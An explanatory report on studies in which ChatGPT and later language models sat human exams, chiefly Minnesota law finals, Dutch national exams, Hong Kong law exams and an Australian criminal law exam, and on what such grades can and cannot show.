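# Chatbots sitting human exams: what the law-school and Dutch national exam studies measured, and what their grades can and cannot show

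## What does an exam grade measure, and what changes when a chatbot sits the exam?

Researchers have published exam studies of chatbots since late 2022. In an *exam study*, a language model, the type of program that drives a chatbot, answers an exam that a school or university wrote for people, and markers grade its answers on the same scale as a student's. Two groups of exam studies have unusually full documentation. One began at the University of Minnesota with *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (Choi, Hickman and colleagues, 2023), which reported an average of C+ on four law exams for ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. The other comes from Delft University of Technology and includes *Can ChatGPT Pass High School Exams on English Language Comprehension?* (de Winter, 2023), which reported a mean grade of 7.3 out of 10 on the national English exams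 of the VWO, the pre-university stream of Dutch secondary schools.

Both grades quickly became outdated. In *ChatGPT performance on multiple choice question examinations in higher education*, Newton and Xiromeriti (2024) gathered 53 studies that had appeared by July 2023. The early versions of ChatGPT passed 13 of 64 exams, while GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, passed 26 of 28. The harder question of what anyone can conclude from such a grade remains.

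### What a grade stands for

An exam tests only part of its subject. A torts exam, on the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, may have ten multiple-choice questions and a few essays out of the thousands an examiner could set. In *Measuring Up*, the testing scholar Koretz (2011) describes tests as tiny samples of behaviour from which people estimate a student's command of a huge subject. *Truth in testing*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, highlights Koretz's comparison with a political poll, which uses a small sample of likely voters to predict an election.

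Like a poll, an exam has a margin of error. Suppose a student could answer 70% of all the questions an examiner might reasonably ask. On ten questions drawn at random, the student will average seven right, with a standard deviation of about one and a half questions, or 15 percentage points, so a score of five or nine would not be very surprising. On a hundred questions, the standard deviation falls to under five percentage points.

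Adding more questions, however, does not narrow the gap between answering exam questions and doing the work they represent. With people, that gap is usually tolerable. Someone who can decide on paper whether a homeowner is liable for a dangerous Halloween decoration can usually also read an unfamiliar judgment and explain it to a client, because people learn these skills together over the same years of study. Everyone who uses grades relies on these skills going together in people, though the exam does not test whether they do.

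Exam conditions also protect the inferences we draw from a grade. *What is the right way of assessing AI?*, an essay from the school assessment company No More Marking, gives the example of a candidate who smuggles in the answers or sees the paper the night before. Examiners disqualify that candidate whatever the score, because a score has no meaning apart from the inferences it supports.

### Rank in the class, or points on a table

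American law schools commonly use a grading curve, which sets grades partly by a student's rank in the class. The University of Texas School of Law's *General Information* requires the mean grade in a first-year class to fall between 3.25 and 3.35, where a B+ counts as 3.30. In large first-year sections, 30 to 40% of the grades must be some form of A, and at least 15% must be B- or lower. Choi and colleagues describe a curve at Minnesota that also averaged about B+ and set a minimum and maximum number of A grades, but did not require any grade below a B. Under such a curve, a C+ is a poor grade, though it still earns credit.

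A curved grade shows how an exam ranked against the others in its class, so the same answers would get a higher grade in a weaker class. Each exam also affects how the others rank, so the Minnesota professors had to remove ChatGPT's answers and recalculate the curve before settling the real students' grades.

The CvTE, the Dutch board for national exams, decided against relative grading. According to its *De normeringssystematiek van de centrale examens vo* (2016), if the average were fixed at, say, 6.3 every year, a stronger cohort would get no credit for being stronger. The board wants a pass in 2020 to require the same knowledge as a pass in 2010. It therefore publishes a conversion from points to grades, which in most cases multiplies the share of points earned by nine and adds a term for that year's difficulty. A score of 53 out of 90 gives a 6.3 when the term is 1.0, and a 6.0 when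 the exam was easier and the term is 0.7.

The choice had consequences in 2012, when the Netherlands tightened its rules for passing. A calculation based on the previous year's results suggested the pass rate would fall by about 8%. It fell by 0.9%, because the board judged that year's candidates to be more able and let their grades rise.

A Dutch 7.3 is much closer than a Minnesota C+ to a plain count of what the candidate got right, but the board still calibrates the scale on people. It sets the yearly term after the exam, using data on how pupils did and, for many subjects, a comparison with an earlier reference paper.

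Researchers often add a percentile, the share of a stated group of candidates who got a given score or lower. De Winter, Dodou and Eisma (2024), in *System 2 Thinking in OpenAI's o1-Preview Model*, placed a model at the 97.8th percentile of a Dutch mathematics exam because 12,842 of 13,134 candidates scored the same as the model or lower.

### How a language model answers an exam

The researcher sends the model a prompt, which consists of a question and usually a short instruction, such as a request to choose between A, B, C and D. The model returns text, and a marker grades it.

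The model builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a model given the text "I walked to the" might put the chance that the next word is "park" at 5% and "store" at 4%. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

How the program picks each word depends on a setting called temperature. In the standard method, it raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. At temperature 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, a word twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely, and at 2 it becomes only about 1.4 times as likely. Close to 0, the program nearly always picks the most likely word, so the same prompt produces nearly the same answer. OpenAI let developers set GPT-4's temperature anywhere from 0 to 2.

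De Winter sent GPT-4 the same three reading questions hundreds of times at each of 21 temperatures. GPT-4 answered two of them correctly at every temperature except the very high ones, where its output became nonsense. It answered the third incorrectly at temperature 0 and correctly about one time in five as the temperature rose. A grade from a single run is therefore only one of the grades the model could have received. Human candidates also have good and bad days, but a pupil who sat the same paper repeatedly would remember it. De Winter went on to have GPT-4 sit the same paper fifty times with no memory of its earlier attempts.

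When a chatbot sits an exam, the researcher has to decide the conditions that an invigilator sets for people, and the studies made different choices. Choi and colleagues used one set of prompts for all their exams and did not tailor them to the questions. De Winter typed into ChatGPT's web page by hand and re-prompted it, asking again or more clearly, when the first reply gave no usable answer. In the mathematics study, de Winter and colleagues left out the exam's figures because one of the models could not take images, and reworded some questions to compensate. Any of these choices can raise or lower the grade.

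A model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The ChatGPT of December 2022 had a cutoff in 2021, so de Winter used only exams from 2022. In the mathematics study, the models had a cutoff of October 2023, five months after Dutch pupils sat the first paper used, so the Delft group repeated the exercise with the paper of May 2024.

One of those models, OpenAI's o1-preview, was an early reasoning model, trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Older models could already write out their steps if the prompt asked for them. OpenAI trained o1 to do this unasked through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback, and the feedback covered the quality of the reasoning. On the 19 questions of the 2023 paper, o1-preview took 617 seconds and produced 53,971 tokens, about three quarters of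 which were reasoning that the user never saw. GPT-4o, which did not have this training, took 161 seconds and produced 16,071 tokens. A reasoning model's grade depends on how much computation goes into each answer as well as on what the model learned in training.

### The cheating question and the capability question

Human exams were an obvious choice for testing chatbots in 2022 and 2023. They already had answer keys and experienced markers, and students had taken the same exams, which gave a scale any reader understands. The timing also helped at Minnesota. Nelson recounts in *Four Professors Reflect on their Globally Reported ChatGPT Experiment* that ChatGPT appeared just before the autumn finals, and that Jonathan Choi proposed the experiment while colleagues were exchanging emails about it. The Dutch exams came with public answer booklets and conversion tables, and one of the English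 exams also came with the scores of 35,698 pupils. OpenAI itself used exams when it presented GPT-4, reporting a score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers.

Teachers had a more pressing motive. Remote exams had spread during the pandemic, and a program that could write passable answers within minutes directly threatened those exams. Newton and Xiromeriti argue that a university loses its basic legitimacy if it cannot reasonably guarantee that an assessment measures the learning of the student named on it.

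That worry raises the question of whether a student could cheat with a chatbot. The exam studies also ask how capable the model is, and their discussions move freely between the two questions. De Winter discusses the integrity of computer-based exams, then states that language models can now outperform average humans in certain areas. Choi and colleagues discuss honour codes, then the memos that practising lawyers might draft with ChatGPT.

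The same grade means different things for the two questions. For cheating, the relevant grade is the one a student could get by using the chatbot in any way. Re-prompting is therefore realistic, as are tailoring prompts to the course and correcting the chatbot's drafts. Choi and colleagues expected a student working this way to do better than their unedited output, so their C+ is roughly a lower bound. How the model arrived at its answer hardly matters either. If a professor reuses an old question whose answer was in the training data, a recited answer earns the student the same marks as a reasoned one, though a new exam removes that advantage. Evidence that chatbots pass is enough to support Newton and Xiromeriti's advice to hold all multiple-choice exams that count towards a result under secure conditions.

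A claim about capability requires more evidence because it covers what the model can do without a person steering it, on questions it has not seen, and by implication on tasks other than exam questions. Any human help makes the claim harder to assess.

### Validity, and where the inference can fail

Specialists use the word validity for the soundness of such a step, meaning how far evidence supports an interpretation of a test score. *Validity*, the opening chapter of the testing standards that three American professional bodies in education and psychology publish together, applies the word to interpretations of scores for particular uses and rejects the phrase "the validity of the test". For example, evidence that a mathematics test is good for placing students in courses does not show that it is good for judging their teachers. The standards also require anyone who proposes a use that the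 test's makers did not support to supply evidence for it. The Dutch board made its exams to certify Dutch pupils, so anyone who reads a chatbot's grade on them as a measure of its ability has to supply evidence for that reading.

The chapter advises looking for rival explanations of a score. For a chatbot, an obvious one is contamination, which means that the exam questions, answers or close copies were in the model's training data. The grade may then reflect recall rather than the comprehension or reasoning the examiner meant to test. Newton and Xiromeriti found that only 28 of the 114 analyses in their review reported any precaution against contamination.

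Marking can also skew the result. The standards give the example of a judge who lets handwriting influence the grade for an essay's content. A chatbot's clean prose could have a similar effect. Choi and colleagues thought ChatGPT's essays were perhaps suspiciously well made for work under a time limit. A marker might reward the polish, or recognise that a machine wrote the answer and mark it down. Blind marking, in which markers do not know which scripts a machine wrote, helps only if they cannot tell from the style. Multiple-choice papers largely avoid this problem, as did the Dutch English exams, where most answers were letters, numbers or keywords.

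The human comparison group needs the same scrutiny. Ninety-nine percent of Minnesota's 2022 law graduates passed the bar exam on their first attempt, so a chatbot that ranks low in that class ranks low among very strong students. The Dutch candidates were reading English as a foreign language, so an average grade among them is weak evidence of how a model compares with native readers.

Finally, a chatbot's grade may not predict how well it does other work, because the link between exam answers and wider ability was observed in people. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, in AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls human benchmarks "meaningless for bots". That is a fair warning about capability, but too strong for the question of cheating, where the human grade is what matters. GPT-4's bar exam result illustrates the warning. The researcher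 Eric Martínez, whose re-evaluation of that result features in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, found GPT-4 particularly weak on the essays compared with practising lawyers. The essays are closer to a lawyer's daily work than the rest of the exam, and a single overall percentile hides the weakness.

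## How did ChatGPT do on four Minnesota law exams?

By 23 January 2023, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, Jonathan Choi, Kristin Hickman, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz had run it through four final exams at the University of Minnesota Law School, marked its answers among their students' and written up the results. A few weeks earlier, Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, had tested a close relative of ChatGPT on a practice version of the bar exam's multiple-choice section and compared its score with published averages for human candidates. The Minnesota professors used exams, including essays, that students were sitting that same term, and ranked ChatGPT against those students. Later studies at other law schools have largely done the same.

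These were postgraduate professional exams. An American law degree, the JD, takes three years and normally follows a four-year bachelor's degree. Minnesota's law school is also selective. According to Law School Transparency's *University of Minnesota*, half of the 222 students who entered in autumn 2022 had an undergraduate average of at least 3.83, on a scale where an A counts as 4. Half had scored at least 168 on the LSAT, the law school admission test, whose top score is 180.

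### Four finals and one set of prompts

Two of the exams came from compulsory first-year courses, Torts and a Constitutional Law course on federalism (the division of authority between the nation and the states) and the separation of powers among the branches of government. The other two came from electives for students past their first year, Taxation and Employee Benefits (the pension and health plans that employers provide). Minnesota grades its electives on a slightly looser curve.

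The Constitutional Law exam had 25 multiple-choice questions and the Torts exam had 10, and both also had essays. The Taxation exam consisted of 60 multiple-choice questions, and the Employee Benefits exam consisted of short and long essays. Altogether, the four exams had 95 multiple-choice questions and 12 essay questions. In all four courses, the final exam counted for most of a student's grade.

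Choi produced the answers but marked none of them. He pasted the text of each question into the 15 December version of ChatGPT with a standard prompt, and Choi and colleagues report no other human intervention in the output. He formatted the answers to look like student scripts, and the professors shuffled them in with the real ones. Hickman, Monahan and Schwarcz then marked the scripts without knowing which came from the chatbot, though Choi later wrote on Twitter that two of the three had guessed correctly, according to Inquirer News' *ChatGPT bot passes US law school exam* (2023). The Taxation exam had no essays, so it did not need blind marking. The professor who ran it personally entered the questions into ChatGPT to keep them confidential.

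### The grades behind the C+

ChatGPT passed all four courses and finished at or near the bottom of each class. The table gives its results, with the grade points that the University of Minnesota Law School's *Grades & Percentiles* assigns to each letter grade.

| Course | Exam | Grade | Grade points | Rank in class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Law | 25 multiple-choice questions, essays | B | 3.000 | 36th of 40 |
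| Employee Benefits | Short and long essays | B- | 2.667 | 18th of 19 |
| Taxation | 60 multiple-choice questions | C- | 1.667 | 66th of 67 |
| Torts | 10 multiple-choice questions, essays | C- | 1.667 | 75th of 75 |

If each course counts equally, ChatGPT's four grades average 2.25 points, which is closest to a C+ (2.333). It did not get a C+ in any of the four courses. Two of its grades were in the B range and the other two were C-. Minnesota puts students on academic probation when their cumulative average is 2.6 or below, so a student with this record would be on probation. The human students averaged a B+ (3.333), more than a full grade point above ChatGPT.

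Only six of the roughly 200 scripts in the four classes ranked below ChatGPT's. Its four results look further apart in letter grades than in ranks, since it earned a B when it ranked 36th of 40 and a C- when it ranked 66th of 67. The curve did not require any grade below a B, so a script near the bottom could still get a B. The grader who gave the C- presumably judged that script a good deal weaker than the others.

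News coverage emphasized that ChatGPT had passed, which is a low bar at Minnesota because instructors there rarely give a D or an F. Hickman told Nelson that few students at a highly competitive law school deserve to fail, and urged caution about calling the result a passing grade. Hickman said ChatGPT "did acceptably but not well". A student with a C+ average would have to attend one-to-one counselling on how to improve.

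### Three ways to ask a multiple-choice question

The professors tried three prompts on the multiple-choice questions. The simplest asked ChatGPT for a single letter. Chain-of-thought prompting also asked it to explain its reasoning, and rank-order prompting asked for its top three choices in order. The numbers of correct answers were as follows.

| Prompt | Constitutional Law (of 25) | Taxation (of 60) | Torts (of 10) | Total (of 95) |
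|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single letter | 21 | 24 | 6 | 51 |
| Chain of thought | 21 | 18 | 5 | 44 |
| Rank order | 20 | 21 | 6 | 47 |

The plain request did best, although earlier work had recommended chain-of-thought and rank-order prompts. Liévin, Hother and Winther (2022), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, reported that Codex, an OpenAI model, answered 60.2% of questions from the United States medical licensing exam correctly when prompted to reason step by step. Bommarito and Katz compared seven styles of prompt and found rank order clearly the best. With it, and with the most favourable settings, their model's first choice was right on 50.3% of the practice bar questions, where guessing would give 25%. They could only speculate about why it worked.

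A different subject or model might explain why neither method helped at Minnesota. Choi and colleagues also suggest a statistical explanation, which is that the best of many prompts will sometimes have won by luck, because one of seven equally good prompts still has to come first. Bommarito and Katz ran 107 sample exams, 41 of them with the winning prompt, but every run used the same practice paper, so the results cannot show whether that prompt would also win on other questions.

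The Minnesota comparison has a milder form of the same weakness, because the professors chose the plain prompt after seeing it score best on the exams whose results they then reported. This cannot have improved ChatGPT's results much. The plain prompt got 51 of 95 questions right, compared with 44 for chain of thought and 47 for another prompt. By the professors' calculation, if two prompts were equally good, gaps like these would turn up by chance about 14% and 26% of the time, respectively, though they concede that 95 questions are too few to rule out a real difference. Six of the seven extra correct answers over chain of thought came from Taxation, where ChatGPT ranked 66th of 67 even with the plain prompt, so a worse prompt could have lowered its rank there by only one place.

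### Where the multiple-choice marks went

ChatGPT's scores depended far more on the subject than on the prompt. It got 84% of the Constitutional Law questions right and only 40% of the Taxation questions, even though the Constitutional Law questions had five options each and the Taxation questions had four. Much of the shortfall in Taxation came from the 29 questions that required mathematics. ChatGPT got 8 of them right, and guessing would have averaged a little over 7. The other 31 required no mathematical reasoning, though some mentioned numbers, and ChatGPT got 16 of them right, about twice what guessing would yield.

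Guessing would often get at least 8 of 29 questions right (p = 0.443), but it is very unlikely to get at least 16 of 31 (p = 0.001). The difference between the two groups of questions is a little less certain. If ChatGPT were equally good at both, a standard test puts the chance of a gap this wide at about 6%, and all 60 questions came from one exam. The direction of the gap is not surprising, though, because the ChatGPT of December 2022 had no calculator and generated numbers the same way it generated words, while a tax calculation can need several exact steps in a row.

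The professors also noticed that ChatGPT tended to do better where the legal rule is much the same across the country than where it varies between states or courts. That would be consistent with a model that learned from text about many jurisdictions at once, and with the good score on the federal constitution. ChatGPT scored 6 out of 10 on tort law, which is mostly state law, but ten questions are too few to support much of a conclusion.

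Compared with the students, ChatGPT did worse on multiple choice, where it averaged the 7th percentile, than on essays, where it averaged the 17th. Even its 21 out of 25 in Constitutional Law was a weak score for that class. Its three multiple-choice scores averaged the 7th percentile, so none could be much above the 22nd, and at least three quarters of that class must have matched or beaten it.

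Choi was not surprised that ChatGPT did better on the essays than on multiple choice. He said in TCB's *ChatGPT Took U of M Law School Exams. It Got a C+* that language models learn to imitate the long-form text people write, such as essays and blog posts, and that OpenAI had not tuned ChatGPT for multiple choice. That may well explain part of the gap, but the two averages also cover different exams. Employee Benefits had no multiple-choice questions, while Taxation had 29 mathematical ones and no essays.

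### The essays

In a common kind of law school essay question, students read a story about some people and work out what claims those people have against each other. Many students learn to answer with a formula called IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion), in which they find the legal issue in the facts, state the rule that governs it, apply the rule to the facts, and reach a conclusion. ChatGPT was good at stating the rule and much weaker at the other steps.

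ChatGPT's statements of the law were mostly sound. In the torts question about a homeowner whose Halloween decoration injured a trick-or-treater, it listed the four elements of negligence (duty, breach, causation and damages) and explained, naming the homeowner, that she had to keep her property reasonably safe for people she invited or allowed onto it. It also stated the law well in a less popular subject, employee benefits. That exam focused on ERISA, the federal statute that governs workplace pension and health plans, and on its notoriously difficult rule about when federal law displaces state law. ChatGPT explained that rule well, citing the statutory language and relevant Supreme Court decisions. It beat the class average on a short question about the technical rules that forbid certain transactions involving a plan.

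ChatGPT did badly at issue spotting, which means finding the legal questions that a set of facts raises without a hint from the examiner. One question on the Constitutional Law exam contained five issues, and ChatGPT clearly identified one. In a torts essay, it missed separate theories of negligence that the facts supported. The main issue in a long Employee Benefits question about remedies was whether ERISA allowed the remedy the claimant wanted. ChatGPT never discussed this and instead wrote about ERISA claims that did not fit the facts and a state-law claim from well outside the course. On another question, about a worker's right to stay on an employer's health plan, it missed the easy point that the employer was too small for the requirement to apply.

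The professors say one of ChatGPT's biggest problems was that it would state a rule correctly, sometimes with the right case, without applying it to the facts. In Torts, it wrote that liability would depend on whether the defendant had caused the injury, but did not ask whether the facts showed causation. In Constitutional Law, it noticed a problem under the Appointments Clause, which governs who may appoint federal officers, and cited some of the right cases. But it did not set out the legal test, identify the facts that raised the problem or reach a conclusion. Although it was usually good at stating rules, for several possible issues on this exam it offered only a sentence or two about cases with similar facts.

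Another reason ChatGPT's answers often lacked conclusions is that it sometimes refused to argue for the most plausible reading when the facts pointed both ways, although law exams reward students who commit to a view and defend it. Choi and colleagues suspect that this reluctance came from its training. OpenAI had people choose the better of the model's responses and trained it further on their choices, partly to make it more truthful, and this may have taught it to avoid strong statements.

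ChatGPT lost some marks more because it had not taken the course than because it lacked legal skill. In Constitutional Law it kept raising procedural due process (the right to fair procedure) and the takings clause (which requires the government to pay for property it takes), which are staples of constitutional law but were not part of this course. A policy question in Torts asked for law-and-economics criticisms of tort cases. The class had presumably learned ideas such as placing liability on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply, but ChatGPT described cases in general terms and mentioned economics only superficially. Its worst essays tended to be on questions that depended on particular cases, theories or doctrines from class.

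ChatGPT did not have the syllabus, which makes its grade harder to interpret. A student who cheated with ChatGPT would know the syllabus and could delete the paragraph on takings in a few seconds. It is hard to say how much the missing syllabus should count when judging the model's legal ability. A practising lawyer who had studied at another school would have made some of the same mistakes, but probably would not have missed four issues out of five.

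The 17th percentile is an average over very uneven work. Some of ChatGPT's essays matched or beat the average student's, and others got the worst mark in the class. In Employee Benefits, it could score near or above the average on one question and near zero on the next. It also had trouble with terms that have a specific meaning in finance, such as "lump sum payment".

ChatGPT's answers contained no grammatical errors or typos, kept the right tone when a question called for a memo to a lawyer, and were well organised. In an answer about a defective product, for example, ChatGPT discussed three possible claims and two kinds of damages one at a time before turning to whether the court should dismiss the case.

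### How the prompts produced an essay

Before settling on their standard prompts, the professors tried different wordings and kept the ones that seemed to produce the best essays. They describe what they learned from these trials as their experience and give no scores.

Every essay prompt specified a tone, and the wording that worked best was "Academic tone. Concise writing, postgraduate level." The professors put this at the end of the prompt because other content could obscure it if it came earlier. Asking ChatGPT to play a law professor or a law firm partner gave poorer results, and so did saying please and thank you. Where the exam had a word limit, they asked for a length within a range, because a maximum alone sometimes produced very short essays and an exact target did not work.

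ChatGPT was already known for inventing plausible references. For the Constitutional Law exam, the only one that required students to cite sources, the prompt told it to refer to relevant court cases and not to fabricate any. The professors gave a similar instruction about sections of ERISA for Employee Benefits. With these instructions, ChatGPT generally cited real cases and described them accurately, though the professors say constitutional cases are unusually easy for a model because so many people write about them. When a question limited students to cases from the course, the prompt included a list of case names. This once led ChatGPT to rely heavily on a case that the class had never read but that had the same name as one on the list.

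For long essays, the professors first asked ChatGPT for an introduction and a table of contents, then prompted it for each section in order by its title. Typing "Continue" whenever it stopped instead tended to produce a meandering essay, because the later sections had no plan to follow.

Some exam questions were also too long for ChatGPT's context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take into account at once. In those cases the professors first pasted in the facts and told ChatGPT to summarise them, then asked for the introduction. They acknowledge that summarising reduces the factual detail in the answer. The essays' main weakness was in applying law to facts, and part of that weakness may come from this method, at least for the longest questions.

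These steps also weaken the claim that nobody intervened, because a person had to ask for each section in turn and supply the lists of cases. On one tax question in the rank-order trial, ChatGPT answered that all the options were correct and kept that answer when repeatedly re-prompted, and the professors marked it wrong. But nobody corrected an answer or gave ChatGPT any legal analysis, so the help was clerical.

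A determined student would have tried many things that the professors did not. They never instructed ChatGPT to follow IRAC, though it did so anyway in Torts but not in Constitutional Law. They also did not rearrange multi-part questions to put each instruction next to the relevant facts, shorten overlong drafts by hand, or give ChatGPT excerpts from the cases the class had read. Better prompts can make a large difference. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), a later trial mainly of students working with GPT-4, found that GPT-4 on its own performed like a mediocre student with basic prompts and beat the average student with the best ones.

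### What the professors concluded

Choi and colleagues called ChatGPT's performance uneven but impressive for a general-purpose program that nobody had trained for law exams. They also concluded that if it kept up the same standard throughout law school, its grades would be enough for a degree, leaving aside graduation requirements that call for other skills. This is their boldest and least supported claim, because it projects three years of study from four exams, with one script in each, and two of the four grades were C-. Different courses could easily have raised or lowered the average considerably.

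The professors worried that a struggling student could use ChatGPT in remote exams to earn a degree that did not show whether the student was ready to practise. They expected weak students and students short of time to gain the most. A student with ten minutes left could submit ChatGPT's answer instead of a blank page, while another could start from its draft and spend the whole exam improving it. Choi hoped to test this by giving students access to ChatGPT and training only some of them to use it.

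The professors advised colleagues to set rules on tools like ChatGPT before an exam, to consider limiting technology during it, and to favour questions that require analysis over those that require only recall of rules. Choi and many colleagues had already banned internet use during in-class exams by late January 2023, according to Dhaka Tribune's *ChatGPT passes law school exams despite 'mediocre' performance* (2023). The professors expected ChatGPT to help practising lawyers write first drafts and generate arguments to choose from, but did not think it could yet replace a lawyer's own work of finding, understanding and reasoning from the sources of law.

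The advice to set more analytical questions followed from the results, since ChatGPT knew the rules but applied them poorly. The professors warned, however, that they expected models to improve at different rates on different types of question, and that it was unclear which types would suit models best in the long run. A later result in taxation, one of ChatGPT's two worst subjects, supports the warning. *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (Blair-Stanek and Tobin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned grades from B+ to A+ on University of Maryland law finals in spring 2026, with a grade in the A range in tax.

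## What have later law-exam studies found, from Hong Kong to Maryland?

ChatGPT earned a C- in tax at Minnesota, and a little over three years later GPT-5.5 earned an A-range grade in tax at Maryland. In between, law teachers in Hong Kong, Australia and the United States gave chatbots their own exams and graded the answers. The grades rose a great deal, but the studies also differed in how much help the model got, who marked its answers and what kind of question it faced. Those choices strongly affected some of the best and worst results.

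Many of the Minnesota essays were what teachers in Hong Kong and Australia call problem questions, with invented people and facts. Those teachers use "essay" only for questions that ask students to discuss an idea, a quotation or a line of cases. Chatbots did much better on discussion essays than on problem questions.

### Twenty-four exams at a Hong Kong law school

Minnesota's exams covered American law, which people discuss widely on the English-language internet. Hargreaves (2023), in *‘Words are Flowing Out Like Endless Rain Into a Paper Cup’*, tested the same chatbot on exams from Hong Kong, a much smaller legal system. Hong Kong is a common-law jurisdiction, where judges make much of the law by deciding cases, as in England, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong teaches all its law degrees in English. Hargreaves, a member of its law faculty, collected past exams from colleagues and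 had the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT answer 24 of them, some whole and some in part. The exams came from two entry-level law degrees, a master's degree and the year of practical training that every future Hong Kong barrister or solicitor must complete. Colleagues then graded the answers.

Hargreaves wanted to know what grade a student could get with almost no effort. Each exam began in a new conversation with a sentence naming the area of law, and none took more than ten minutes. Hargreaves reworded one question in each of two exams, after ChatGPT had invented a legal test in one and replied in the other that it had no information on the topic. Otherwise, Hargreaves submitted the answers for marking even when the law in them looked wrong.

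The markers knew that a machine had written the answers, and a surprising number had predicted or hoped that it would fail, which may have lowered some grades. A quick reading could instead raise a grade. The land law marker skimmed the answers and thought they might earn a C, then failed them after a closer look.

ChatGPT passed 14 of the 24 exams and failed 10. Three of the passes were on the border of the A range, four were mostly in the B range, and the other seven were weaker. At Minnesota, where instructors rarely give a D or an F, the same chatbot had passed everything, so the pass rates at the two schools are not comparable. The pattern within the Hong Kong results is more useful. Sorting the 24 exams by the kind of question the professors submitted gives this:

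| Questions in the exam | Exams | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays only | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Essays and problem questions | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Problem questions only | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The one essay exam that ChatGPT failed asked whether the course textbook was Eurocentric, with examples from its first four chapters, but ChatGPT did not have the book.

The failures on problem questions resemble those at Minnesota. An employment law exam gave students two pages of facts about a restaurant and three employment contracts. ChatGPT could not take in so much text at once, so Hargreaves entered the text in pieces. The answer got the wage rate wrong and missed that the contracts broke the minimum wage law. A patent question asked for a judgment, but ChatGPT listed possible claims without ranking them by strength. The marker concluded that it "does not know the value of what it says", which is similar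 to the Minnesota complaint that ChatGPT would not commit to a view.

ChatGPT also struggled with local law. Its three best exams, in legal philosophy, international environmental law and international tax, asked for essays on subjects that people write about everywhere. Two essays on how Hong Kong courts had approached a problem, one on dishonesty in criminal law and one on challenges to COVID-19 measures, each got a D. Hargreaves came close to a controlled test of this with a comparative law question that asked students to recommend amendments to a constitution they had studied. He ran it once for Canada and once for Thailand. The Canadian answer was much longer and cited case studies and literature, including two articles that did not exist, while the Thai answer cited nothing.

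It is hard to separate the effect of fictional scenarios from that of Hong Kong law, because many of the failed exams combined the two. The public international law exam needed no local law, but it had a three-page scenario about two fictional states, and ChatGPT failed the main question with an answer that the marker called "nonsensical". This suggests that a long fictional scenario could make ChatGPT fail even when no local law was involved. The study covered 24 exams that colleagues had volunteered, so it can't show much more about the causes.

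ChatGPT also invented Hong Kong cases with believable names. For a commercial law exam, it gave a 1993 citation from the Court of Final Appeal, which did not exist until 1997. In the Minnesota study it had mostly cited real cases. Hargreaves attributes the difference to training data, since Hong Kong's law reports and most scholarship on its law are behind paywalls, and much of the open discussion is in Chinese. That is probably right, but Hargreaves's opening sentence to ChatGPT also left out the Minnesota study's instruction not to fabricate.

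In Hong Kong, the contract law marker narrowly failed both chatbot answers but thought them better than those of "a non-trivial minority of students". This comparison is more useful than the grade to a teacher worried about cheating.

When GPT-4 came out, Hargreaves reran three of the exams with it. The constitutional law grade rose from between a C and a D to between a B and a C. GPT-4 wrote a B-level answer on the comparative law exam, which its predecessor had done badly on, and a much better answer than before in equity and trusts, though it relied too heavily on English cases. Hargreaves expected that an F on a problem-based exam might become a D within a year, a C the year after and an A soon after that. The Maryland results came fairly close to that timetable.

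### Ten hidden scripts in an Australian criminal law exam

Hargreaves had measured the bare minimum and left open how much a more careful student could gain. Alimardani (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence vs. law students*, tested this with the criminal law final exam that 225 undergraduates at the University of Wollongong in Australia took in the second half of 2023. The supervised exam lasted three hours. One section was a case study in which students had to identify the offences and judge whether a prosecution would succeed. The other had a short essay and some short-answer questions.

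Alimardani generated ten sets of exam answers with AI. For five, he entered only the exam questions. For the other five, he added detailed instructions on how to answer, along with lecture transcripts, slides and other course material. InnovationAus' *Aussie study casts doubt on OpenAI benchmarks* reports that he used OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 and Google's Bard. He and a research assistant copied the answers by hand into official exam booklets under invented names and student numbers. Five tutors each marked two of them among the real scripts without suspecting anything.

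The students averaged about 40 marks out of 60. Alimardani gives the results of the AI papers in University of Wollongong's *I got generative AI to attempt an undergraduate law exam*:

| AI papers | Marks | Average share of students beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Five with the question only | Three failed, two barely passed | 4.3% |
| Five with detailed prompts and course material | 50%, 51.7%, 60%, 73.3%, 78% | 39.9% |

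In a class of 225, the plain papers beat about ten students on average, and the prompted papers beat about ninety. The best plain paper beat 14.7% of the class, and the worst, from Bard, got 17 marks out of 60. The prompted papers ranged from a bare pass to a strong result and averaged a little under 63%, about two marks out of 60 below the students' average.

Alimardani concluded that a student who simply copied the question into an OpenAI model would have a 50% chance of passing. Two of the four papers produced this way passed, but four papers are far too few to support that prediction, as the result is consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The results were also unstable, since one of the failures came from GPT-4, the stronger of the two OpenAI models.

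The gain from prompting looks large, but the study cannot show what caused it. The prompted papers had both better instructions and the course material, and either could account for most of it. Alimardani also coordinated the course and prepared the exam, so he knew better than any student what a good answer needed and which lecture material mattered. A cheating student would probably do a little worse. Even so, the direction of the effect agrees with other work. TaxProf Blog, a news site on tax law and legal education, reported that in Choi and Schwarcz's trial at Minnesota, GPT-4 with the best prompts beat even the average student who had AI help.

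Alimardani was a consultant for OpenAI at the time, according to University of Wollongong's *What happens when law students go head-to-head with GenAI?*. The study set out to test OpenAI's bar exam claim and found that none of the ten papers beat 90% of the students, so the result did not flatter the company despite this tie. A consultant to an AI company might also be unusually good at prompting, which would be one more reason to treat the prompted papers as the work of a skilled user.

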